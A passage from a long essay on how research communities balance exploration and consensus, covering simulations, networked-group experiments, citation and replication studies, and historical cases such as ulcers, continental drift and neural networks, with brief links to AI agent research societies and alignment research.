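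Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, copying a random researcher from the top tenth, resembles Wu's rule. It preserved some variety but helped only when the halves of the problem were largely separate, because otherwise researchers still received advice that suited someone else's project. The second, an AI that recommended the best single change to each researcher's own strategy, helped under a much wider range of conditions. It helped more when researchers spent their own time on the choices the AI could not advise on.

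That personalised AI has a large advantage, since it knows each researcher's full strategy and the true effect of every change it considers. Fazelpour and colleagues found that it still worked, though slightly less well, if it sometimes suggested a random change instead. But the researchers in the model recognise bad advice immediately, so they lose one round at most. In practice, someone who asks for help with an unfamiliar method may not discover for years that the advice was wrong.

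### When researchers misjudge an approach

The scientists in all these models learn the height of an approach as soon as they reach it. A community can settle on a low peak because nobody has found a higher one, but it can't misjudge the height of a peak it has reached. Landscape models can therefore show how rules for searching and copying affect which approaches people try, but they are little help in studying the misjudgements in Zollman's bandit models. Alignment researchers, who cannot yet test their techniques on stronger AI models, could fail to find a better approach or misjudge the ones they have.

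Assuming that scientists can see height accurately also makes mavericks look better than they should. Alexander and colleagues pointed out that if scientists sometimes misjudge what they try, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time because an earlier visitor had dismissed it. Suppose that half of approaches are valuable and that a first visitor overlooks the value of 30% of those. An approach that one visitor has dismissed then still has a 23% chance of being valuable. Revisiting it is a better use of time than trying a new approach with a lower chance, but a maverick would try the new one.

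Researchers have started to give these roles to AI agents that do real research, where trying an approach doesn't immediately reveal its value as it does in the models. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a deployment of about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them act as principal investigators, each with a fixed role. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and sceptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. They compete for computing time by writing proposals, which three AI judges score separately for method, value and boldness. A human sets the topics and budgets but assigns no tasks. The agents share results at periodic conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead, much like Wu's pauses between rounds of copying.

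The first topic was how to improve the pretraining of language models, with no technique specified. The work soon converged on building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, even after counting the computing used to train the small model. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested whether the method still uses less computing when the small model's training is counted. They did not all reach the same answer, whereas on a simulated landscape they would all have found the same height.

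Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with an unorganised population or a central planner that has the same computing budget. They also describe the proportions of mavericks, followers and sceptics as first settings. So it is too early to tell whether the roles improved the research, and whether the agents converged on a good idea or stopped looking for alternatives too soon. But researchers can restart a city of agents with the same topic and budget and a different share of mavericks, an experiment that no human funder could run.

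## Experiments with groups of people solving problems

Participants in laboratory experiments decide for themselves when to copy a colleague, whereas in the simulations the modeller decides this. The experimenter controls only whose results each participant can see. The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether groups search better when their members see less of one another's work, and differences between the tasks seem to explain much of the conflict.

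In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their own scores and their network neighbours' scores. Group members tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different answer was just as good. Long-range links helped when the problem needed little exploration, while local cliques helped when it rewarded a broad search. This fits the landscape models, in which fast copying is harmless when there is only one peak but can leave everyone on a low peak when there are several.

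### A search game in which faster communication helped

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players had 15 rounds to look for high-scoring points on a hidden two-dimensional landscape, and could see where their neighbours had searched and what they had scored. Each player had three neighbours in all eight networks, but the networks differed in path length, the average number of steps between two players. Groups with shorter paths scored higher, even though the problem was supposed to favour slow communication.

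*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* includes a new analysis of 232 of these games. Groups' average scores were 4.65 points lower for each extra step of path length, a difference of about 8 points between the shortest paths (2.20 steps) and the longest (3.87). Chance would rarely produce such a strong pattern if each game is treated as a separate observation (p = 0.010). The evidence is weaker if each network is treated as one observation, because there are only eight networks (p = 0.082).

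The same paper repeats the game with groups of 16 language-model agents, all built on one model. Without instructions about where to start, nearly every agent chose the centre of the map, and path length made no clear difference. When an added sentence of instructions had them start at random, shorter paths helped, as they had with people. This instruction raised the agents' average score by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3.

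### Groups that did better with less contact

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. The players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time. Two of the 56 possible combinations each unlocked a new ingredient that opened a separate line of development. Both lines led to steadily better remedies, but after the third step a group could make further progress only by combining ingredients from both.

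In the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of 72 trials. The 12 partly connected groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players saw only their partner's results, and after that they took turns visiting another pair for three trials. Seven of the partly connected groups found both of the ingredients they needed to combine, and all seven combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. If contact made no difference, a gap that wide would appear about once in 200 experiments.

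The fully connected groups were ahead at first. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials, so the whole group was soon working on one line. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average. They did not then start the other line, which would have meant accepting lower scores for a while.

Separating the pairs did not guarantee variety either. In three of the partly connected groups, all three pairs happened to develop the same line, as should happen in a quarter of groups if pairs choose at random. In two others, the pairs started on different lines, but the less successful pairs switched after a visit, before their own line had produced what the group needed.

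In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 people with training in statistics or data science. They ran eight trials, each with two groups that worked on the same problem from the same starting points. Seven trials had groups of 10 and one had groups of 20. Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model. In one trial they predicted a company's weekly sales using any of 14 variables, which allows 16,384 models. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model. In the efficient groups, everyone saw the group's four best models. In the others, each person had a place in a virtual ring and saw the models of their four nearest neighbours.

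The ring groups' best model was better than the efficient groups' best in all eight trials, by 20% on average. Ring groups found the best possible model in four trials, and efficient groups never found it. The efficient groups led after the first round, when 64% of their members copied the best model available. Members of both kinds of group explored equally often, but ring members discovered 36% more solutions because they started from more varied models.

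The software helped trap people on low peaks, because it returned them to their previous model whenever a change made their score worse. Brackbill and Centola wanted to represent fields where people are under pressure to improve at every step. In their simulations, letting people sometimes move to a worse solution did not change the overall pattern. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about cautious, step-by-step research than about fields where people are free to start again.

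### Taking breaks from one another

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people saw one another's work, whereas Brackbill and Centola varied whose work they saw. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 attempts at each map. Some groups saw one another's latest routes in every round, some in every third round and some never. The table counts an attempt as close if it had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route.

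| Players saw others' routes | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Attempts that were close | Close attempts that the player then improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 8.0% | 7.1% |

People in constant contact got close to the answer more often, but then rarely improved on what they had. Attempts were both close and followed by an improvement 0.5% of the time with constant contact, 0.9% with occasional contact and 0.6% with none (the product of the last two columns).

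Occasional contact had a statistically significant advantage over constant contact once Bernstein and colleagues controlled for differences between maps and players, but it did not differ significantly from no contact. However, the average route was worse in groups without contact, and equally good in groups with occasional and constant contact. A community that needs only one member to succeed therefore has less to gain from contact than one in which everybody needs a good solution.

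Even the player with the best route benefited from seeing worse ones, because they contained correct legs that the best route lacked. These gains were largest when players had just spent time apart. People can also get stuck on their own past success, as well as on a colleague's. When the software let players reload their own best route with one click, they tried fewer new routes and the gains largely disappeared. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials.

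*Facts and Figuring* (2014), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared how networks affect gathering facts and forming theories. In it, 417 people worked in networks of 16 on a mystery like the board game Clue. Networks made up of tight cliques solved it best. In the most clustered network, people duplicated less of one another's fact-finding but registered fewer distinct theories, because clustering encouraged them to copy their neighbours' theories. The loss of variety may have done little harm because a mystery of this kind has one answer, which enough facts will reveal. It could matter more in a field where the same facts fit several theories.

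### Why the results conflict

The experimenters did not all compare the same amounts of contact, and they gave players different ways to escape from a poor solution.

| Task | More contact | Less contact | What a player could change at once | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a map | Three neighbours, short paths | Three neighbours, long paths | Everything | More contact |
| Developing a remedy | All five others | One partner, then visits | Any mix of the ingredients found so far | Less contact |
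| Choosing a statistical model | The four best models in the group | Four nearest neighbours | One variable, or copy a whole model | Less contact |
| Finding a route | Both others, every round | Both others, every third round | Everything | Less contact |

In the best of the eight networks that Mason and Watts tested, each player saw the work of only three of the other 15. None of the eight let every player see everyone else's work. In Brackbill and Centola's rings of ten, the average path between two people was only 1.7 steps, so good models could still spread quickly. In the successful networks in both experiments, people saw only a few others directly, but information could reach the rest of the group in a few steps.

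Derex and Boyd gave a different explanation. On a map where players can go anywhere, one lucky guess can move a group off a low peak, but when each discovery depends on earlier ones, a group that has neglected a line of development has to start it from the beginning, where the results are worse than those it already has. Research programmes that take years to build up skills and equipment seem more like the remedy task than the map.

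The length of a game also matters when every round counts towards the score. Suppose one group scores 20 points in each of the first two rounds and 80 in every round after that, while another scores 20 in each of the first seven rounds and 90 after that. The second group finds the better solution, but its total is lower until round 37. After 15 rounds, the first group's average is 72 and the second's is 57. Mason and Watts's players had 15 rounds and Derex and Boyd's had 72, so slow explorers had more time to make up for low early scores in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

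People's copying habits may explain some of the remaining conflict. An earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman predicted that slow networks would outperform fast ones on rugged landscapes, but its agents copied more readily than people do. In Mason and Watts's game, players moved close to a neighbour's last position only 54% of the time, and they were still fairly spread out at the end. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), well-connected networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, and poorly connected ones did better when agents copied the most successful contact. Following the majority slows the spread of a new solution, because several people must adopt it before others will. Like Wu's rule of copying a random better colleague, it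 can preserve variety without cutting any links.

People in contact can also work out solutions together that none of them would find alone. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models both copying and this kind of collaboration. Sparse networks gave better results when the agents mostly copied, and dense networks did when they mostly collaborated. The paper also reports that fully connected groups that collaborated for at least one round before copying beat groups arranged in a line, on both their best and their average solution. The experiments on remedies, statistical models and routes did not let participants talk through problems together, so they provide evidence about seeing other people's results but little about working with them.

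Individuals in a network have an incentive to copy what others have found. *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks* (Mason, 2011) describes a search game in which players gained by exploiting others' discoveries, though the group did better if they explored. This is the free-riding problem from the bandit models, and changing who is connected to whom does not remove it.

### What a game with a known score leaves out

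In all four tasks in the table, players learned the exact value of a solution as soon as they tried it. The experiments therefore test whether a group converges on a solution that is only locally best, but not whether unlucky results lead it to abandon a good option, as in the Zollman effect. A group may have less need to limit information sharing when its scores are reliable.

Without such feedback, seeing other people's answers can also mislead a group. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks, describes evidence that people who see one another's judgements come to hold a narrower range of opinions, make larger collective errors and become overconfident. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (2016) reports that result from a study in which people repeatedly answered questions after seeing others' answers. The risk in these cases comes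 from sharing opinions that nobody has checked, not from sharing accurate scores too quickly.

The games are also short, and the stakes are low. A set of 17 attempts at a route took at most 14 minutes, and the 72 trials of the remedy game took about 36 minutes. Brackbill and Centola's participants could earn no more than $10. Nobody had a career or a laboratory invested in a solution, so the games leave out the inertia that slows real scientists.

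Players' habits may also change over time. Mason, Suri and Watts (2016), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, analysed 571 experiments over two years. With experience, people became less generous in a game about contributing to a common fund, but more cooperative in a search game like Mason and Watts's. Researchers who work together for years might therefore explore more than strangers do in a single session, though the opposite result in the common-fund game makes it risky to generalise.

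The known score also lets an experimenter call a consensus premature. Alignment researchers have no such score. Outside judges can take its place, as in *Effects of Network Connectivity and Functional Diversity Distribution on Human Collective Ideation* (2023), where groups worked on open-ended tasks such as writing a story and experts rated their final ideas on a five-point scale. But such ratings reflect experts' current opinions, and if a field has settled too early, its experts may share the mistake.

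## What data on real science show about concentration and diversity

Real fields don't come with a known score for each approach, so researchers who study them instead track which topics scientists choose, which papers get cited, who enters a field, and which claims hold up in later experiments. Only the last of these comes close to measuring whether a community finds the better approach, which is what the models are about. The others mostly measure concentration, and a field can be concentrated because its researchers stopped looking too early or because they found something that works.

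### How widely scientists search

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, treated biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules. They linked two molecules if they appeared in the same article, and used millions of articles to follow the network's growth over 30 years. Scientists mostly worked close to molecules that were already central.

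The team also tested thousands of search strategies on a supercomputer to see which would uncover new knowledge with the fewest experiments. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), efficient strategies took more risks as a field matured and looked for links between more distant molecules. Real fields became more cautious as they matured. They seem to stay with familiar subjects after Peirce would have advised a funder to start on something else. But the comparison depends on what counts as progress. Although a new link between two obscure molecules extends the network, another result about a well-known molecule may do more for patients.

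In a companion study, which UChicago Medicine also describes, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans found that scientists were six times more likely to repeat a known link between chemicals than to report a new one. The proportion stayed stable over 25 years. Papers with new links earned more citations on average, but their success varied more, and the researchers argued that the extra reward did not make up for the risk. The average also leaves out failed attempts that were never published.

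Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023), in *The clinical trials puzzle*, found a similar pattern in 356,403 clinical trials over four decades. More than 96% of the trials involved proteins that earlier trials had already targeted. At that rate, targeting every protein that a drug could act on would take 170 years. The paper's model reproduces the pattern by assuming that developers prefer proteins that already have many drugs, which leaves only about 21 new targets a year.

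Part of the 96% is unavoidable, because most drugs go through several trials and only one trial can be the first to test a given protein. Developers also have good reason to choose a protein on which other drugs have worked safely. The figure therefore can't show how many of the repeated trials would have been more useful elsewhere.

AI tools may concentrate research further. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify papers that applied AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not. But on a map that places similar papers close together, samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the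 same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, and some overlapped closely, apparently without their authors noticing.

The range most likely narrowed because scientists used AI where data were plentiful. Hao and colleagues found almost no connection with a topic's funding or existing impact. The convergence therefore arises differently from that in the simulated monocultures, where researchers take advice from the same system.

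The 4.63% is the gap between AI papers and other papers, not the amount by which science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, and papers that share any one technique would probably cover less ground than papers that use all the others. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, though the productivity gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of their evidence concerns older machine-learning methods that find patterns in existing data. AI agents that can propose and run experiments might widen the search or narrow it further.

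### Concentration that reflects success

Researchers in a field can also concentrate their attention on a few papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that this happens when too many papers come out at once. Readers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and new ideas face so much competition for attention that none gains a following. Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects.

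| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the top 0.1% | 9 years | Less than a year |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work instead of developing it | 49% | 13% |

The last row depends on how later papers cite earlier work. A paper counts as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on. In a large field, researchers often cite famous papers to show where their own work belongs, which lowers the disruption scores of newer papers even when their ideas are original. The rows are therefore not independent evidence.

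Chance can also make citation rankings change more often in small fields. If two papers average 10 and 12 citations a year, random variation will reverse their order in about 30% of years. If they average 1,000 and 1,200, it almost never will. A large field could therefore have more stable rankings even if its scientists were just as open to new ideas.

Another possibility is that a young field tries several directions, finds a productive one, and grows because of it. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they cannot rule this out, but they doubt any early set of ideas could guide a field well for many decades. When they compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the passing years, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going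 from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would therefore raise it by 0.18, much less than the 0.49 in the table.

A field can also keep making progress while its list of famous papers stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein. It came out in 1976 and has led the list every year since 1982, while the field has changed a great deal. Its position shows that biologists still need to measure protein, but is little evidence of whether they have neglected a better theory.

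Concentration alone can't show whether a field has too little diversity, because in Kitcher's model it is sometimes best for everyone to use the same method. In the example with 20 researchers and a better method whose ceiling is 0.6, everyone should use that method if the other's ceiling is below about 0.08, but some should use the other if its ceiling is higher. Counts of papers and citations would show the same concentration whether or not a community was right to put everyone on one method. To tell these cases apart, researchers need either an independent check on the results or an event that changes who works in a field for reasons unrelated to the merits of its approach.

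### Independent teams and reliable claims

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. They checked these claims against independent data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on human cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time.

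Most claims (89%) had support from only one paper. Among effects that were consistent across the robotic experiments, single-paper claims replicated 19% more often than chance would predict, while claims with an average of about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5% more often. This is a reason not to treat all repeated research as wasted. For their six-to-one ratio, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans counted any paper that linked a familiar pair of chemicals as repetition, even if it addressed a new question about them.

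Repetition was less useful when the same people did it. Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, while papers by separate teams agreed 88.9% of the time. Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims that had several supporting papers, and measured how far a few scientists dominated the work on each. The odds that a claim would replicate were 0.36 times as high if it came from the most centralised community as if it came from the least centralised. For example, if claims from the least centralised community replicated 80% of the time, those from the most centralised would replicate 59% of the time. Claims also replicated more often when the supporting teams used different methods and drew on different earlier papers.

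A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with only one supporting paper. The extra papers added little evidence because teams that share members and methods can repeat the same mistake.

Centralisation may result from a claim's weakness rather than cause it. If outside laboratories fail to confirm a claim and don't publish, the only supporting papers will come from the original group, so the community will look centralised. Danchev and colleagues found that communities became more centralised when the first confirmation came from a team that included one of the original authors, and suggested that outsiders were staying away. Unpublished failures could produce the same pattern. Either way, centralisation would be a useful warning to readers, but adding outside teams would make claims more reliable only if centralisation were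 causing the unreliability.

This evidence supports the idea that communities need independence, but it concerns a different error from the Zollman effect. The centralised communities kept publishing support for claims that did not hold up, whereas in the Zollman effect a community abandons a good option. Support for a false claim can persist if experiments share the same errors. In Zollman's model, each batch of trials is independent, so further tests eventually expose a bad option. To correct shared errors, a field needs different methods as well as more data.

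The same caution applies to these studies, because James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote this one and those on molecules, citations and AI tools. Agreement among unconnected teams would be stronger support. Vasan and colleagues worked separately, as did the economists who studied what happens when a leading scientist dies.

### Outsiders after the death of a star

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied scientists' deaths because they change a field for reasons unrelated to its merits. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts to define 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers, then compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still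 alive.

After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and often did not cite the star. The increase was largest among highly cited work. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for long-run citations rose by about 38%, while those with below-average citations showed no clear increase.

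The change was modest in absolute terms. A subfield had about 3.3 papers a year by non-collaborators, so an 8.6% increase amounts to one extra paper every three or four years.

The stars apparently did not keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders, since the increase was larger after the deaths of the most accomplished stars. It was smaller where a star's collaborators held influential positions or received much of the subfield's funding, though several of these comparisons were imprecise.

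This is the strongest evidence here that the people in a field, and not just the merits of their ideas, determine which approaches it pursues. The results were similar when the deaths were sudden and nobody could have prepared for them. As in Akerlof and Michaillat's model of hiring, established scientists can keep a view dominant, though in this case outsiders mostly seem to have stayed away by choice. The fall in collaborators' papers also fits Kitcher's warning that a research programme may shrink quickly when a central figure leaves.

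It is less clear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. High citation counts show that other scientists used the papers, but they don't measure whether the new approach was better than the star's. The newcomers' results did not generally overturn earlier findings. Azoulay and colleagues called the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, and suggested that gatekeeping might help a young field by letting its members build on shared assumptions and methods. Many of the stars had also opened up their subfields, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one.

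### Missing evidence on abandoned approaches

None of these studies directly tests whether sharing fewer results would help. In an essay in *Science*, *A crowded frontier*, Evans argued that the rapid circulation of results has crowded scientists onto the same frontier, where they imagine the same combinations of ideas. But *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) reports that biomedical scientists combine only a small share of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and are quicker to combine those that lie close together in the citation network. Results may therefore spread too fast within specialities and too slowly between them. A general cut in communication would slow the spread between specialities even further.

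To observe the Zollman effect in real science, researchers would need many cases in which a field dropped an approach, and a way to find out how well each approach would have done. Publication records rarely show how an abandoned approach would have done. Robots can supply some of this information by testing combinations of drugs and genes whether or not anyone finds them interesting. Danchev and colleagues used such tests to check published claims. The same data could also reveal strong effects that nobody had published on. Researchers could then ask whether scientists had overlooked those effects or given up on them too soon.

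## Historical cases of consensus that came too early

Sometimes a field returns to an approach it had abandoned and finds that it works. Historians can then identify what the field missed and for how long. Familiar examples are the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, continental drift and neural networks. Critics often add the dominance of the amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research, although that case is still unresolved.

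### Stomach ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid. Researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and reported no bacteria. Almost three decades later, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium now known to be the major cause of ulcers. They received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman used the case to illustrate his model of how shared results can mislead a research community. In his account, so many doctors read and believed Palmer's study that nobody went on testing the bacterial hypothesis.

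Palmer's stain showed the structure of tissue well but was unsuitable for finding spiral bacteria. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer ask why he did not use silver stain, as Warren and Marshall later did. Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and had pointed out the problem with the ordinary stain, in a paper that Palmer cited. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial hypothesis still deserved work in the 1950s and that information had spread too poorly among scientists, which is the opposite of Zollman's diagnosis.

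Palmer's study may also have come too late to matter much. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in detail. The search could have missed work in other languages or outside the PubMed database, but it suggests that most researchers had dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

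Doctors had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Edward Rosenow, the best-known advocate of a bacterial cause, claimed in 1915 that streptococci commonly started ulcers, but others could not reproduce his results. He thought the bacteria spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. By 1940 critics had rejected his theory. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced an operation on the nerve that controls acid secretion. It worked well enough to remain a leading treatment until the late 1970s. During the Second World War ulcers became common among soldiers, which led many doctors to blame stress.

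The majority therefore had evidence for its view, but read too much into it. By the time Warren and Marshall proposed their hypothesis, acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine. But less acid would help an ulcer heal whatever had started it, so this success was weak evidence about the original cause. The ulcers also tended to return when treatment stopped. Still, researchers who thought ulcers had several causes were partly right. Duggan and Duggan (2006), in *The possible causes of the pandemic of peptic ulcer*, argue that infection does not adequately explain why the disease became so common in the nineteenth century and later declined.

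Missing tools explain only some of the delay. Flexible endoscopes later made it much easier to take fresh stomach samples, and nobody grew the bacterium in a laboratory until 1982. But doctors already had silver stains and antibiotics in the 1950s. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, and the authorities fined him for it. Warren got the idea by following up on bacteria he noticed in a biopsy in 1979, not from dissenters like Lykoudis.

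Radomski and colleagues argue that in a real example of Zollman's problem, a community must pursue the better hypothesis and then abandon it mainly because misleading results spread widely. They think such cases are rare, because a misleading result usually starts a controversy instead of ending one, and a widely read study has more readers who might notice its mistakes. The mechanism could still operate under conditions that historians have not identified, but the ulcer case is poor evidence for restricting communication.

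### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass. He pointed to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of oceans. He also cited traces of ancient ice sheets in South Africa, South America, India and Australia, which made more sense if those lands had once lain together near the South Pole. Geologists explained the matching fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that the light rock of a land bridge could not sink into the denser rock of the ocean floor.

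Wegener's proposed mechanism was the weak point of his theory. He suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, and in 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too small. Jeffreys also argued from earthquake data that the rock beneath the continents was too stiff for them to move. Wegener had expected Greenland and Europe to move apart by about two metres a year, because he dated their separation at least a hundred times too recently. An international survey of longitudes between 1925 and 1933 found no significant movement. At the true rate of roughly two centimetres a year, the continents would have moved about 16 centimetres in that time, too little for the survey to detect.

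Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, but his theory still had capable supporters. In 1923 Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, travelled to South America to compare its rocks with those of Africa, and found strong similarities. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the trip after the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly lobbied for it. In 1929 the English geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could move the continents, which is part of the modern explanation.

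In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia estimated how strongly a geologist of the 1930s should have believed in continental drift. They started with a probability of 5%, to allow for geologists' distrust of speculative theories, and judged how likely each piece of evidence would be if continents moved and if they did not.

| Evidence | Probability if continents move | Probability if they are fixed |
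|---|---|---|
| Signs of ancient climates that do not fit the continents' present positions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Similar fossils on separate continents | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks across the Atlantic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coastlines that fit together | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American data that fitted a rival model of the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 81, which raises the probability of drift to 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject the theory. They say that small changes to the starting values make little difference, but the result depends heavily on how well geologists thought the rival theories explained the evidence. If a geologist who believed in land bridges gave the fossils a probability of 0.3 on fixed continents instead of 0.1, the probability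 of drift would fall to 59%. If the geologist also made the same change for climates and rocks, it would fall to 14%. A geologist could therefore reasonably have doubted drift, though even a 14% chance would have justified more work on so important a theory.

New measurements changed most geologists' minds. Between 1954 and 1960, researchers used the magnetism of ancient rocks to work out where the continents had been when the rocks formed. Surveys of the ocean floor then revealed bands of magnetised rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new floor formed there and spread outwards. Most geologists accepted that continents move by the late 1960s, more than half a century after Wegener's first lecture. Much of that delay was probably unavoidable, because nobody in the 1920s had the instruments to make these measurements.

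Social resistance mattered too. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes attacks on Wegener as an outsider, and notes that most geologists had ignored a similar theory that the American Frank Taylor published in 1910. Pellegrini (2019) argues that rationalist accounts of the controversy overstate how much evidence sways scientists. But most geologists changed their minds within about a decade of the new measurements, which is faster than one would expect if social resistance had been the main obstacle. Drift also differs from the ulcer case in that the minority who supported it stayed active, especially outside North America, and had detailed evidence ready when the measurements arrived.

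### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple perceptrons had severe limits.

The best-known example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit switches on if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold. Each weight must therefore exceed the threshold by itself, but their sum must not. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. These requirements contradict one another, because if two numbers each exceed a threshold of zero or more, so does their sum.

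A network with a middle layer can solve the problem, for example with an extra unit that detects when both inputs are on and cancels the output. But researchers had no established way to train such a layer. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron to more layers would lead nowhere, though they called it important to check whether this was true. Over the next decade, most AI researchers worked on programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules.

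A minority continued to study neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In a 1974 thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos described the method underlying backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to adjust each connection. The method attracted little attention until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train middle layers to pick out useful features of the data.

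Computers of the early 1970s could have trained networks as small as some of those in the 1986 paper, so missing hardware does not explain the 17 years between *Perceptrons* and the revival. A larger community might well have found or noticed backpropagation sooner. But in a later edition of their book, Minsky and Papert said that progress had almost stopped before the book first appeared, because researchers lacked an adequate theory. If so, historians may have blamed *Perceptrons* for a decline that was already under way, as with Palmer's study.

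Hardware matters much more for the second part of the delay. Machine learning converged on neural networks only after one won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Training that network took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 could perform at most about 36 million per second, so the training would have taken more than 400 years. The contest also relied on over a million labelled photographs, which nobody could have collected cheaply before the internet. More neural-network researchers in the 1970s might have improved the theory, but they couldn't have produced the result that eventually persuaded the field.

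### The amyloid hypothesis

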